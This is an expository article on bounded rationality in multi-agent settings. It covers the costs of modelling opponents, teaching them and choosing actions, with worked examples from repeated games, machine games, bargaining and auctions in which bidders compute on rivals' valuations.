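# How agents divide effort between modelling others, managing how they are modelled, and choosing actions

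## Three tasks that draw on one budget of thought

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or a program. An agent among other agents has to divide its thinking between three tasks: working out what the others will do, influencing what they expect of it, and choosing its own action. Time and computation are limited, so effort on one task usually leaves less for the other two. Economists, game theorists and computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem since the 1950s, mostly one at a time.

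Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996) observed in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* that a player in a repeated interaction does three things at once. It plays the game, ideally with the strategy it believes to be best against its opponent. It tries to learn the opponent's strategy, but only as far as this bears on its own choice. And if it thinks the opponent is learning too, it may engage in "training", which means acting to shift the opponent's beliefs and push the opponent towards a strategy that suits the player better. They added that a model of all three behaviours together would need much more work. They analysed a smaller case, in which one player follows a fixed strategy and the other tries to learn it. Even then, learning can take exponentially long. They left mutual learning, and players who manipulate each other's learning, to later research.

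The three tasks differ in what they produce. Modelling others produces predictions of how likely another agent is to take each possible action in each situation that may come up. The model behind a prediction can be as crude as a tally of past moves or as elaborate as a simulation of the other agent's reasoning. Managing how one is modelled changes other agents' predictions by changing what they believe about one's goals, abilities and strategy. This helps only if they then act differently. Choosing actions produces the move itself, given whatever predictions the agent has by then.

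One move can serve two of these tasks. A negotiator who refuses a low offer is choosing an action and also influencing what the other side expects in later rounds. Measuring how an agent divides its effort therefore requires measuring the thinking behind its moves rather than counting the moves themselves.

### The Battle of the Sexes

Mor and colleagues illustrated training with a game that economists call the Battle of the Sexes. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, tells it as the story of two people who want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach, the other Stravinsky, and both would rather hear the wrong composer in company than the right one alone. Game theorists write such a situation as a payoff table, which lists what each player receives for every combination of actions. With A for one concert and B for the other, and the row player's payoff first, the table looks like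 this:

| | Column player chooses A | Column player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row player chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A strategy is a rule for what a player does in every situation it may face. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Both players choosing A is an equilibrium of this game because either player's payoff would drop to 0 if that player alone switched. Both choosing B is an equilibrium for the same reason.

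The game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, where each player picks at random among actions with fixed probabilities. If the row player chooses A two thirds of the time and the column player chooses A one third of the time, neither can gain by changing. On average, they meet in only four rounds out of nine and each earns 2/3 per round, less than either would get by always giving way to a partner who insists.

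In a repeated game, the same players face the same payoff table every round and can respond to what happened earlier. A player's type is the set of private facts about it that the others have to infer, such as its goals, costs and habits. How stubborn someone is about concerts would be part of their type.

Now suppose the two play ten rounds, and the column player starts by choosing B. The row player can give way and choose B every time, collecting 10, or it can insist on A. If the column player holds out for k rounds before switching to A, the row player earns nothing in those rounds and 2 in each remaining round, for a total of 2(10 − k). Insisting beats giving way only if k is below 5. For example, insisting earns 14 if k = 3 and 6 if k = 7.

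Whether the lesson is worth teaching depends on k, which depends on the partner, so the row player needs a model of how the partner learns. One candidate is fictitious play, an old rule in which a player counts the opponent's past moves, treats their frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays the best response. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) describes it as probably the best-known learning rule of this kind. A column player who follows it switches to A once more than two thirds of the row player's recorded moves are A. If the column player remembers one earlier B, the switch takes three rounds of A, and insisting earns the row player 14. With two remembered Bs it takes five rounds, and the row player breaks even. With three it takes seven, and the row player would have done better to give way. The partner follows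 the same rule in all three cases, so the row player also needs to know what the partner remembers.

A rough model can be enough if the row player is willing to revise it. Suppose the partner will either switch after two rounds or never switch. A row player who plans to insist to the end must think a switch more than 62.5% likely for insisting to be worthwhile. One who watches the third round, and gives way from the fourth if the partner still has not switched, earns 16 if the partner switches and 7 if not, and needs a probability of only more than one third. The effort spent on modelling therefore makes teaching worthwhile at a lower probability of success.

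When both players teach, the row player insists on A and the column player insists on B, each waiting for the other to learn, and both earn nothing for as long as this lasts. Two accommodating players do no better, because the row player then chooses B while the column player chooses A. If the two available actions are to insist for ten rounds or to give way for ten rounds, the payoff table is the original one with every number multiplied by ten, so deciding whether to teach is the same problem as the original game.

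Talking first may not solve the problem either. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, considers a version in which an employer and a job candidate each name a wage, and the candidate is hired only if the two match. Because they prefer different wages, any discussion beforehand is itself a bargaining game and may end without agreement.

Teaching can leave both players better off. Shoham and colleagues give a game in which the row player gets a higher payoff from Down than from Up, whatever the column player does. If the row player plays Down every time, an attentive column player settles on Left, and each round gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player keeps playing Up instead, the column player learns to answer with Right, and they get 3 and 2. Until then, the row player gets only 1 per round, from Up against Left. If the column player takes k rounds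 to switch, ten rounds of Up give the row player 30 − 2k, compared with 20 for Down, so the break-even point is again k = 5. Shoham and colleagues conclude that among several agents "one cannot separate learning from teaching". The column player learns from the row player's moves whether or not the row player has thought about what they teach.

### A budget or a price

Suppose an agent has a budget T, the total computation, time or attention it can spend before it must act. Let x be the effort it spends on modelling others, y the effort on managing how they model it, and z the effort on choosing its action. The agent wants the x, y and z that give it the highest expected payoff, subject to x + y + z ≤ T.

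This sum is only a way of accounting for effort, and nobody has published it as a theorem. It has no implications until someone specifies how payoff depends on the three amounts. In the concert example the amounts interact, because effort on teaching is wasted without some effort on modelling. The sum also treats the tasks as separate. When a single calculation yields both a prediction and a move, adding x, y and z counts the same work twice.

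The closest published work comes from the theory of auctions and other mechanisms. In *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, Larson and Sandholm study agents who must compute or gather information to find out what they want. Each agent decides how much effort to put into each problem on a list that includes the other agents' problems as well as its own. Its payoff is the value of what it gets, minus what it pays and the cost of its deliberation. This covers two of the three tasks, since working on a rival's problem is a way of predicting the rival. The list does not include effort spent on managing how others see the agent.

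Larson and Sandholm reduce an agent's payoff for each step of thinking, whereas the one-line version sets a fixed budget. Thinking within the budget doesn't reduce the payoff, but the agent can't think beyond it. A model that reduces the payoff at each step need not set a limit. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) trace the two approaches to two economists of the 1980s. Abraham Neyman restricted players to finite automata, simple machines with a set number of internal states, which limits how complicated a strategy can be. Ariel Rubinstein let players choose their automaton but made their payoff depend on its size.

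Halpern and Pass illustrate the difference with an example. Someone gives you a long odd number and asks whether it is prime. You win $2 for a right answer, lose $1,000 for a wrong one, and get $1 for declining to answer. If you have a fixed budget of computation large enough to settle the question, you should settle it, because unused computation is worth nothing. If computation reduces your payoff, you should decline once the number is so long that finding the answer would reduce it by more than the extra dollar you would win. Halpern and Pass expect that most people would take the safe dollar when the number is large.

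Formally, a budget is a special kind of cost. Larson and Sandholm's *Miscomputing Ratio* models a deadline as a cost that is zero up to the limit and infinite after it. A deadline and a cost per step of computing can still lead to different behaviour. In the sealed-bid auction the paper studies, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who face only a deadline can do no better than to work on their own valuations. If each step of computing has a cost, there can be equilibria in which a bidder spends some effort working out a rival's valuation.

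*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) uses a simple penalty for complexity, subtracting a constant c from each player's payoff for every unit of size of the automaton it uses. Any equilibrium without randomness remains an equilibrium under this penalty, however large c is, because a machine with a single state can repeat the same action forever. In the Battle of the Sexes, "always A" and "always B" both remain equilibria, so the penalty doesn't determine which concert the two players attend.

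### Why standard theory has no such problem

In the textbook account of equilibrium, none of the three tasks takes any effort. Choosing an action takes none because, as Halpern and Pass point out, traditional game theorists let players compute as much as they like without any effect on their payoffs. Modelling others is already done, since in Osborne's account each player chooses the best action given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct. Players also have no reason to manage how others model them in the idealised setting Osborne describes, where their opponents keep changing and nobody expects a present action to affect how others behave later.

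Mailath calls rational choice and correct expectations "two heroic assumptions" and asks where players are supposed to get their knowledge of one another. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Brandenburger and Aumann, 1995) shows that, for two players, it is enough for equilibrium that both know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures, meaning what each expects the other to do. Mailath does not find this much of an improvement on assuming equilibrium outright. A player who knows the other's conjectures already has what modelling is meant to provide. Mailath thinks learning from experience is the best justification available. But in the evolutionary models he surveys, players do not realise that their own behaviour may affect what opponents do later, and they typically ignore the possibility that opponents are adjusting too. These players may reach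 an equilibrium without any of them trying to influence what the others learn.

The theory of repeated games does allow present actions to influence later ones, since a strategy can respond to everything that has happened so far. In equilibrium, however, each player still has correct beliefs about the other's whole strategy, including how it responds to any attempt at teaching. The assumption that computation is free also becomes much stronger. In ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes, a player could face 349,525 different histories and has two actions available after each, so the number of strategies without randomness is 2 to the power 349,525, which has more than 105,000 digits. Shoham and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect players to contemplate so many strategies. They doubt that equilibrium is much of a guide to complex games, though they trust it more when the underlying game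 is simple and repeated many times.

Counting the effort of thought in players' payoffs can leave a game without an equilibrium. In standard rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. Halpern and Pass give strategies that randomise a larger penalty than those that do not. Against any opponent, some fixed choice does at least as well as a random one before penalties, and its penalty is smaller, so neither player randomises. But in every pair of fixed choices, at least one player would do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass regard this as a feature, a sign that some basic notions need rethinking, and they show that equilibria return under natural conditions, such as when randomising carries no penalty.

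Halpern and Pass count the computation needed to run a strategy against a player, but not the computation needed to work out which strategy is worth running. They assume players already know this from long experience or prior analysis. An agent new to a situation lacks that knowledge, so it also has to decide how much thought to put into choosing a strategy.

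## What a further step of thinking is worth

An agent can treat the next step of thinking as one more possible action, and weigh its expected benefit against the effort it takes. The arithmetic is simplest when there are no other agents. Suppose a safe action yields 5, and a risky one yields 0 or 12 with equal chance. The risky action yields 6 on average, so an agent that had to act at once would take it. Now suppose the agent can first work out what the risky action will yield. It then takes the risky action if the answer is 12 and the safe one if the answer is 0, which yields 8.5 on average. The calculation is therefore worth 8.5 − 6 = 2.5, before subtracting the effort, measured in the same units. The agent should do the calculation if the effort is 1, but take the risky action without calculating if the effort is 3.

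Computer scientists define the value of a computation as the expected payoff of the best action after the computation, minus the expected payoff of the best action now, minus the value of the resources the computation uses. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this measure to decide which lines of play a game program should examine. Their Othello program comfortably beat alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, set out the general procedure. The agent keeps the action that looks best so far as its default. It carries out whichever computation has the highest expected net value, repeats this until no computation has a positive expected net value, and then takes the default action.

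A computation is worth something only if it might change the agent's choice. If the safe action yielded 12, the agent would take it whatever it learned about the risky one, and the calculation would be worth nothing. The calculation has its highest value, 3, when the safe action yields 6 and the two options look equally good.

Some steps are useful only in combination with later ones. Suppose the safe action yields 2, and the risky one yields the sum of two amounts, each 0 or 6 with equal chance, which the agent can look up separately. After the first look-up, the risky action's expected payoff is either 3 or 9. Both are above 2, so this step alone can't change the choice, and an agent that looks only one step ahead won't take it. But if the first amount is 0, looking up the second is worth 1, because half the time it reveals that the safe action is better. Looking up the first amount, and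 the second only if the first is 0, therefore adds 0.5 on average and takes 1.5 steps on average, so it is worthwhile if each step costs less than 1/3. The definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) allows for this by counting the benefit of continuing optimally after the step, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that whenever the one-step-ahead agent would think further, the optimal agent would too. The reverse is often untrue, so looking only one step ahead tends to make an agent stop too early.

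Hay and colleagues also proved that the optimal agent's expected number of thinking steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. In the opening example, where a step costs 0.1, the limit is 25 steps. The limit applies only to the average. Suppose an agent has to bet on heads with one of two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads either a third or two thirds of the time, but the agent doesn't know which. It can simulate tosses of the second coin at a small cost. If heads and tails alternate, they cancel out, so the agent could be as undecided after a thousand tosses as it was at the start. The next toss would still be worth its cost, because the earlier costs can't be recovered. The total cost can therefore exceed anything the decision was worth.

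### Deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation takes computation, as does estimating whether that estimate is worth making, and so on without end. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the example of someone who can take either $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The person could try a calculator or buy a book of algorithms that might help, but may not know whether the calculator can handle the problem or whether the book is worth buying. Someone who can't find the best action has no obvious way to find the best procedure for choosing one, so theories in which limited agents choose optimal procedures seem self-contradictory.

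Lipman answers by starting with the agent's possible actions and adding every way of thinking about which is best, then every way of thinking about those ways of thinking, and so on, past all the finite stages if necessary. He proves that this process reaches a point where the agent's options already include every method it has for settling its doubts. The agent must then choose the option it perceives as best. This removes the contradiction for economists who model such agents, but it is less useful to the agent, whose perceptions may be completely wrong.

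In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian judge programs instead of individual decisions. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better in the environment where the agent will operate. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, argues that a best program must exist, because a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many. That program might reason about its own reasoning or follow a crude rule of thumb. Either way, it doesn't have to justify its own selection, so the regress never starts. A designer still has to find the program, but can do so in advance.

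The opening example shows when the best program will think about its thinking. Suppose the agent faces that choice many times, and calculating lowers its payoff by 1 in half the cases and by 4 in the rest. A program that always calculates averages 8.5 minus 2.5, or 6. A program that never calculates also averages 6. A program that first checks which reduction applies, and calculates only when it is 1, averages 6.75 minus whatever checking takes away. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the payoff by less than 0.75.

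Recent AI agents face the same trade-off. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for language models to manage long tasks. In one, a controller picked each next job in a single step. In the other, it assessed progress, proposed several jobs and weighed their value. This deliberation drew on the same budget of model calls as the work itself. On a test of rebuilding computer programs with Claude Opus 4.8, the deliberating controller scored lower than the simpler one with 400 calls (56.6% against 62.7%) but higher with 1,200 (67.2% against 65.3%). With GPT-5.5 and 1,200 calls, it scored 71.5% against 63.7%, partly because the simpler controller stopped after using about 18% of its calls.

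Agents can also learn to make decisions less often. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised Atari-playing agents for each decision and let them choose how long to hold an action before deciding again. Given the same number of decisions in training, these agents outscored ordinary ones in 75% of games while making 3.6 decisions per second instead of 12.

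### When the others are thinking too

Both experiments gave agents tasks without rivals. In the single-agent theory that Schut and Wooldridge describe, the agent's thinking doesn't affect how the world changes in the meantime, so the loss from a delay depends only on its length. When other agents are thinking too, the loss also depends on what they do during the delay.

*Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) mentions the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants can buzz quickly or think for longer and be surer of the answer. Suppose two contestants are each right 60% of the time if they buzz at once and 90% of the time if they think for another second. Only the first to buzz may answer, ties are broken at random with equal chance, and a right answer scores 1 point while a wrong one loses 1. Answering at once is worth 0.2 points on average, and answering a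 second later is worth 0.8, so a contestant with no rival gains 0.6 from the extra second. Against a rival who also waits, waiting earns 0.4 and buzzing at once earns 0.2, so the extra second is worth only 0.2. Against a rival who buzzes at once, waiting earns nothing and buzzing at once earns 0.1, so the extra second loses 0.1. It is an equilibrium for both to wait, and also for both to buzz at once. Each contestant therefore needs some idea of how long the other will think to judge what the extra second is worth.

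An agent alone can't lose by learning something for free, since it can ignore what it has learned, but an agent among others can lose if they know it has learned something and act differently as a result. Among others, it can also spend computation on another agent's problem, as Larson and Sandholm's bidders do.

### Games between programs

Bounded optimality also needs adjusting, because other agents are part of the environment and the best program for one agent depends on which programs the others run. *Algorithmic Rationality* handles this with what Halpern and Pass call a machine game, in which each player picks a program before play begins. The program takes the player's private information and some random bits, and produces an action. A complexity function assigns each run of the program a number, which might represent its running time, memory use or code length. A player's payoff can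 depend on everyone's complexity as well as everyone's actions, so the model covers races like the one for the buzzer.

The primality game, with its $2 for a right answer, $1,000 penalty for a wrong one and $1 for declining, is a machine game with a single player. Suppose the numbers are odd and 31 digits long, printing a fixed answer costs nothing, and testing a number costs $2. About one in 35 such numbers is prime, so always answering "composite" loses about $27 a time on average. Testing earns $2 and costs $2, so it nets nothing. The best program declines every time and earns $1. Yet for any particular number, a program that prints the right answer without testing would earn $2. When it takes computation to tell one piece of private information from another, the strategy that is best on average may therefore not be best for each piece the player might receive, as it would be in ordinary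 game theory.

Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium when randomising carries an extra charge, however small. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and call the charge ε. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Before any charge, rock earns s − p, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. A random strategy earns a weighted average of these, which can't exceed the largest. After the charge, it earns at least ε less than the best fixed move, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. No pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium either, because in a draw either player could switch to a winning move, and otherwise the loser could.

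Halpern and Pass's own proof assumes that the best fixed choice is the one that beats the opponent's most likely move, which isn't always true. If the opponent plays rock 45% of the time, scissors 40% and paper 15%, paper beats the most likely move but earns only 0.05 on average, while rock earns 0.25. The conclusion still holds, because the argument from weighted averages doesn't need that assumption.

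The missing equilibrium has limited practical importance. If both players randomise evenly, neither can gain more than ε by changing. Halpern and Pass also consider a version in which randomising does not directly reduce a player's payoff, and computation reduces it only after the first 10,000 steps. This game has no equilibrium either, because no fixed number of coin tosses produces a probability of exactly one third. But players can get extremely close to one third by tossing a coin twice, assigning three of the four results to the three moves, and repeating the two tosses if the fourth comes up.

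Lowering players' payoffs for the computation they use can also create equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Halpern and Pass's version, both get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets −5. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. If the players know there will be N rounds, both defect in the last one. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. In experiments, people often cooperate anyway.

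Tit for tat, a strategy that does well in tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2. This reply needs memory to count rounds, whereas tit for tat needs none in this model because the program receives the opponent's last move as input. Suppose any program that uses memory loses α from its total payoff, and payoffs in round m are multiplied by δ^m, with δ between 0.5 and 1. The last-round gain in an N-round game is then worth 2δ^N, so counting isn't worthwhile if α is at least that large. With δ = 0.9, this threshold is about 0.70 in a ten-round game but only about 0.01 in a 50-round one.

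A program without memory could still defect at random and sometimes hit the last round. But it is at least as likely to defect in the round before, where it gains 2 and then loses at least 6 when the opponent retaliates. If δ is above 0.5 and there are more than two rounds, the expected loss from defecting early is larger than the expected gain from defecting in the last round. Two players who both use tit for tat are therefore in equilibrium, and they cooperate throughout.

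This makes cooperation possible but not certain, because always defecting needs no memory either and remains an equilibrium. Without discounting, defecting in the last round always gains 2, so a smaller fixed penalty for memory would not deter anyone. Halpern and Pass propose an experiment in which players can see how many rounds remain. If they play differently with the counter, the effort of keeping count may be part of why players cooperate without one.

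Halpern and Pass show that equilibria return when randomising carries no penalty. Each player has a finite list of programs that don't randomise and can pick from it at random, and only the complexity of the program it ends up running reduces its payoff. There must be finitely many possible pieces of private information, and a computer must be able to calculate the game's probabilities and payoffs. The proof treats each program as one action in a finite game whose payoffs already account for complexity. Every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and Halpern and Pass show that a computer can draw programs with the probabilities this equilibrium requires. They add that randomising without penalty is easier to accept as an assumption if each player actually runs a fixed program and the probabilities describe what the others believe about which one it is.

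### What the charge is for

The tit-for-tat result depends on what counts as complexity. In Rubinstein's 1986 model, the game repeats endlessly and each state in a player's automaton counts against that player. Each state fixes one action, so tit for tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Against tit for tat, a machine that always cooperates earns just as much with one state fewer, so a pair of tit-for-tat players is not in equilibrium. Once one player uses that simpler machine, the other does best to defect every time.

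Players who always cooperate never use the state that punishes defection, so dropping it raises their payoff. They can avoid this problem by making the state part of normal play. Suppose both players defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, starting over whenever the other breaks the pattern. Each now needs two states just to follow the pattern. If the players are patient and each state reduces their payoff only slightly, neither gains by dropping one. In 1988 Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein proved that two automata in equilibrium always have the same number of states. An opponent with n states can put a player in at most n different situations, so the player never needs more than n states of its own, and the same applies to the opponent.

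Neyman's limit on the number of states also permits cooperation when the number of rounds is known. Halpern and Pass find it less convincing as an explanation of why people cooperate, because the strategies are complicated. The players take random actions for a while and then have to remember them, which requires a large automaton.

### The choice of program

In all of these models, running a program can reduce a player's utility, but choosing one does not. Lipman counts both automaton papers among the theories that face the regress. In the primality game, a player who could pick a program after seeing the number could pick the one that prints the right answer, and all the work of testing the number would go into the choice, where it wouldn't reduce utility. Halpern and Pass prevent this by making players choose before they receive their private information, but they have no such safeguard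 for strategic reasoning. Running tit for tat takes almost no computation, but showing that nothing does better against it takes a fairly long argument, and the players get the result of that argument with no loss of utility.

One remedy Halpern and Pass suggest is to penalise players for switching away from the program they already use. This would explain why people stick with a strategy they know to be imperfect, but it could also explain almost any other behaviour, since a large enough penalty turns any set of strategies that computers can run into an equilibrium. To get predictions from the model, researchers would have to measure the penalties separately from the behaviour they want to explain.

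Halpern and Pass also suggest starting each player with a few programs that it understands well. One of these is to think, which may produce more programs or better estimates of how the existing ones will perform. The player can stop thinking and act whenever it believes its options are good enough. Halpern and Pass left this for later work, noting that if players also have to compute their probabilities and payoffs, it is unclear what would count as the best decision for a player who hasn't finished computing them.

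## Working on one's own problem or on the opponent's

Suppose two delivery companies each have to plan next week's routes by Monday. They could plan separately, or they could pool their deliveries, drive fewer miles and share the savings. Neither can solve any of these planning problems perfectly in time, so each has to choose what to compute. Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, modelled this situation as a game in which each agent's strategy includes what to compute.

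At each time step, an agent can work on its own problem, the other agent's problem or the joint problem, without seeing what the other is working on. Computing doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, but it stops at a deadline. One agent, the proposer, then offers the other a payment to pool their problems, and the other can only accept or refuse. If it accepts, they carry out the proposer's joint plan, and the proposer keeps the plan's value minus the payment. If it refuses, each carries out the plan it has found for its own problem. The value of that plan is the agent's fallback, and an agent refuses any offer below it.

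### Forecasting an algorithm

The companies use anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready at any moment and improve it if they get more time. For example, a routing program might start with a workable route and keep looking for shorter ones. To decide which problem to work on next, an agent has to estimate how much each answer would improve. It can do this with a performance profile tree, which summarises earlier runs on similar problems. Each node is the value of the solution after a certain number of steps. Each branch has a probability, the share of past runs at its starting node that went on to the next value.

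Suppose half of past runs reached a value of 4 after one step and the other half reached 10. In the second step, half of the runs at 4 rose to 10, while the runs at 10 stayed there. Before starting, an agent expects a value of 8.5 after two steps. The second step adds 3 on average if the first yields 4, and nothing if it yields 10. The tree also distinguishes between runs that reach the same value by different paths. A run that has just risen to 10 may still be improving, while one that has been at 10 since the first step may be stuck.

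An agent can also run the algorithm on its opponent's problem and use that problem's tree to predict the opponent's fallback. Its model of the opponent then has the same form as its model of its own future thinking.

In later papers, Larson and Sandholm call the solution of such a game a deliberation equilibrium. Each agent's strategy covers both what it computes after every possible result and what it then offers or bids, and no agent can gain by changing either part.

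### Before the bargaining

An agent that knows it won't make the offer should work only on its own problem. Its payoff depends on its own plan whether or not there is a deal, because the proposer has no reason to pay it more than it would earn alone. It therefore doesn't need to predict the proposer. If the two companies do pool, nobody drives the routes it planned, and the planning only raises the amount the proposer has to pay it.

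The proposer's choice is simple if both algorithms are predictable and the deadline is known. Suppose it could reach a value of 8 on its own problem, and the opponent's fallback will be 6. If the proposer could reach a joint plan worth 16, it should work only on that, because it would give the opponent 6 and keep 10. If the joint plan would be worth only 13, it would keep 7, so it should work only on its own problem. It never gains by splitting its time, because it will use only one of the two plans. If spending half its time on each produced a plan worth 7 for its own problem and a joint plan worth 14, it would end up with 8 instead of 10. It also has no reason to compute on the opponent's problem, since it already knows the opponent's fallback.

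When algorithms are unpredictable, an agent can benefit from computing on its opponent's problem. Suppose the opponent's fallback will be worth 4 or 10 with equal chance, and the proposer's own plan is worth 3 no matter how long the proposer works on it. If the proposer spends all its time on the joint problem, it gets a joint plan worth 16. It can then offer 10, which the opponent always accepts, and keep 6. Or it can offer 4, which the opponent accepts half the time, leaving the proposer with 12 or 3, an average of 7.5. Suppose instead that the proposer could learn the fallback by spending one step on the opponent's problem, and that losing this step would reduce the joint plan to 15. The proposer could then offer exactly the fallback and keep 11 or 5, an average of 8, so the step is worth taking even though it makes the joint plan worse.

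Things get more complicated if neither agent knows who will make the offer. Suppose a coin toss decides, and each agent has two steps. The first agent's own plan is worth 8 after one step and the second agent's is worth 4, with no further improvement. The joint plan is worth 11 after one step and 17 after two, and a plan nobody has worked on is worth nothing. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium:

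- If both put everything into the joint plan, each gets 8.5 on average. The first agent could get 9.5 by moving one step to its own problem.
- If both split their steps, pooling isn't worthwhile, and they get 8 and 4. The second agent could average 4.5 by putting both steps into the joint plan.
- If only one splits its steps, it could do better by secretly putting both into the joint plan. The other would still offer enough to match the fallback it expects.

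Only mixed equilibria remain, so each agent has to make what it computes unpredictable to the other. In the last case, an agent gains because the other believes in a fallback that doesn't exist. Larson and Sandholm proved in general terms that such games exist, but the inequalities in their proof can hold together only if they are all equalities, which would leave both agents indifferent. The example here supports their conclusion without that problem.

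*An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (Larson and Sandholm, 2002) removes the single-offer restriction and lets the two agents take turns making offers while they compute. The equilibrium strategies are equivalent to those of the one-offer game, because the agents compute and make no offers until the first deadline.

### Bidders who study their rivals

In the bargaining game, computing uses up time but doesn't reduce anyone's payoff. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm studied bidders who can compute for as long as they like, but whose payoff falls with each step. Larson and Sandholm distinguish two ways of taking rivals into account. In weak strategic computation, a bidder uses what it already knows about its rivals' algorithms. In strong strategic computation, which they later call strategic deliberation, a bidder uses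 its own computation to work on a rival's problem.

Suppose A and B are bidding for a delivery contract, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. A's valuation is 80 or 20 with equal probability, and A can find out which at almost no cost. B's valuation is 60 with probability 1/4 and 5 otherwise. B must pay 4 to work out its own valuation and 1 to work out A's.

B can't profit by bidding without working out its own valuation, because that valuation averages 18.75, which is below anything A will bid. If B works out its own valuation, at a cost of 4, it wins when that valuation is 60 and A's is 20. This happens one time in eight and gains B 40, so B averages 5 − 4 = 1. B could instead work out A's valuation first, at a cost of 1, and then work out its own only if A's is 20. It would win just as often but pay the 4 only half the time, for an average of 5 − 1 − 2 = 2.

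Looking at A's problem helps B because it often lets B skip its own. In examples like this one, looking is worthwhile if the chance of skipping one's own problem, multiplied by the effort that problem would take, exceeds the effort of looking. Here the product is 1/2 × 4 = 2, and looking takes 1. If computing carried no penalty before a deadline, B would save nothing by looking.

An ascending auction, in which bidders raise the price in the open, wouldn't help B much. A low-value A drops out at 20, but B only sees this by outbidding A, and by then it has bought a contract worth 18.75 to it on average. Larson and Sandholm compared the main types of auction by whether bidders ever have reason to take their rivals' valuations into account:

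| Auction | Unlimited free computing | Free computing up to a deadline | Costly computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, winner pays second-highest bid | No | No | Yes |
| One item, ascending price | No | No | Yes |
| One item, winner pays own bid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One item, descending price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several items, generalised second-price rule | No | Yes | Yes |

When winners pay their own bids, every bidder wants to know how low a bid would still win. When there are several items and a deadline, a bidder lacks the time to value every combination, so it benefits from knowing which ones it might win. Bidders with predictable algorithms never compute on a rival's problem in either kind of second-price auction, although they may still reason about what the rival will find.

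### The experiments

These results show that strategic deliberation can occur in purpose-built examples, and Larson and Sandholm looked for it in more realistic problems in *Experiments on deliberation equilibria in auctions*. Two firms bid for a job, the lower bid won, and the winner received the other firm's bid or the buyer's maximum price, whichever was less. One set of planning problems came from a real dispatch centre with 15 trucks and 300 deliveries. Larson and Sandholm divided the deliveries between the two firms and created 1,000 routing problems for each by repeatedly drawing 60 deliveries at random. The other set came from a standard benchmark in which a factory schedules 100 jobs on one machine and pays penalties for lateness. They built performance profile trees from runs on these problems and used a program called Gambit to find every Nash equilibrium. Gambit could handle only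 coarse trees, two steps deep.

When a computing step on the rival's problem cost a firm as much as a step on its own, neither firm worked on the rival's problem in any equilibrium. Each firm still had to predict what the other would do. For example, in one scheduling game a step cost the first firm 50,000 and the second 25,000, and the buyer would pay up to 100,000. Only the first firm computed in one equilibrium, only the second in another, and both randomised in a third.

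In the routing auctions, firms deliberated strategically, meaning they studied their rivals, only when the cost was low enough. At 1,000 a step, a firm studied its rival some of the time in almost every mixed equilibrium, but at 2.5 million it never did. Many of the same games also had equilibria in which one firm worked on its own problem and the other did nothing, so a low cost made strategic deliberation possible but did not guarantee it.

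In one scheduling auction, a small discount was enough to make a firm start on its rival's problem. A step on the firm's own problem cost 100. The firm ignored the rival's problem if a step on it cost 97 or more, but below 97 the only equilibrium had the firm start there. By the rule above, a step at that price is worthwhile only if it lets the firm skip its own problem about 97% of the time. This roughly fits one of the published scheduling trees, where about 96% of runs reach the lowest cost category after one step. A firm can't make money by underbidding a rival that has reached that category.

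Larson and Sandholm warn that strategic deliberation might also appear under equal costs if agents could take more steps. In the auction between A and B, suppose each step costs B 1, whichever valuation it is working out, and B needs four steps for its own valuation but only one for A's. B's total costs are the same as before, so it still studies A first.

*How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions* (Pernoud and Gleyze, 2024) shows that even identical bidders may investigate a rival's valuation before their own. In one example, there are two bidders and ten equally likely valuations, and the cost of information is proportional to how much uncertainty it removes. Learning one's own valuation exactly costs 2.30 units. A bidder could instead find out whether its rival's valuation is in the upper or lower half, then learn its own exactly only if it falls in the same half. This costs 2.19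 units on average and is still enough to bid correctly. In the paper's full model, identical buyers study their toughest competitor first, even when information costs are close to zero. Losing buyers often never learn their own valuations precisely, so their bids cluster around the average. With three or more buyers, the seller earns less than standard theory predicts. The seller can reduce this loss by admitting a random selection of buyers, because a strong rival might then be absent.

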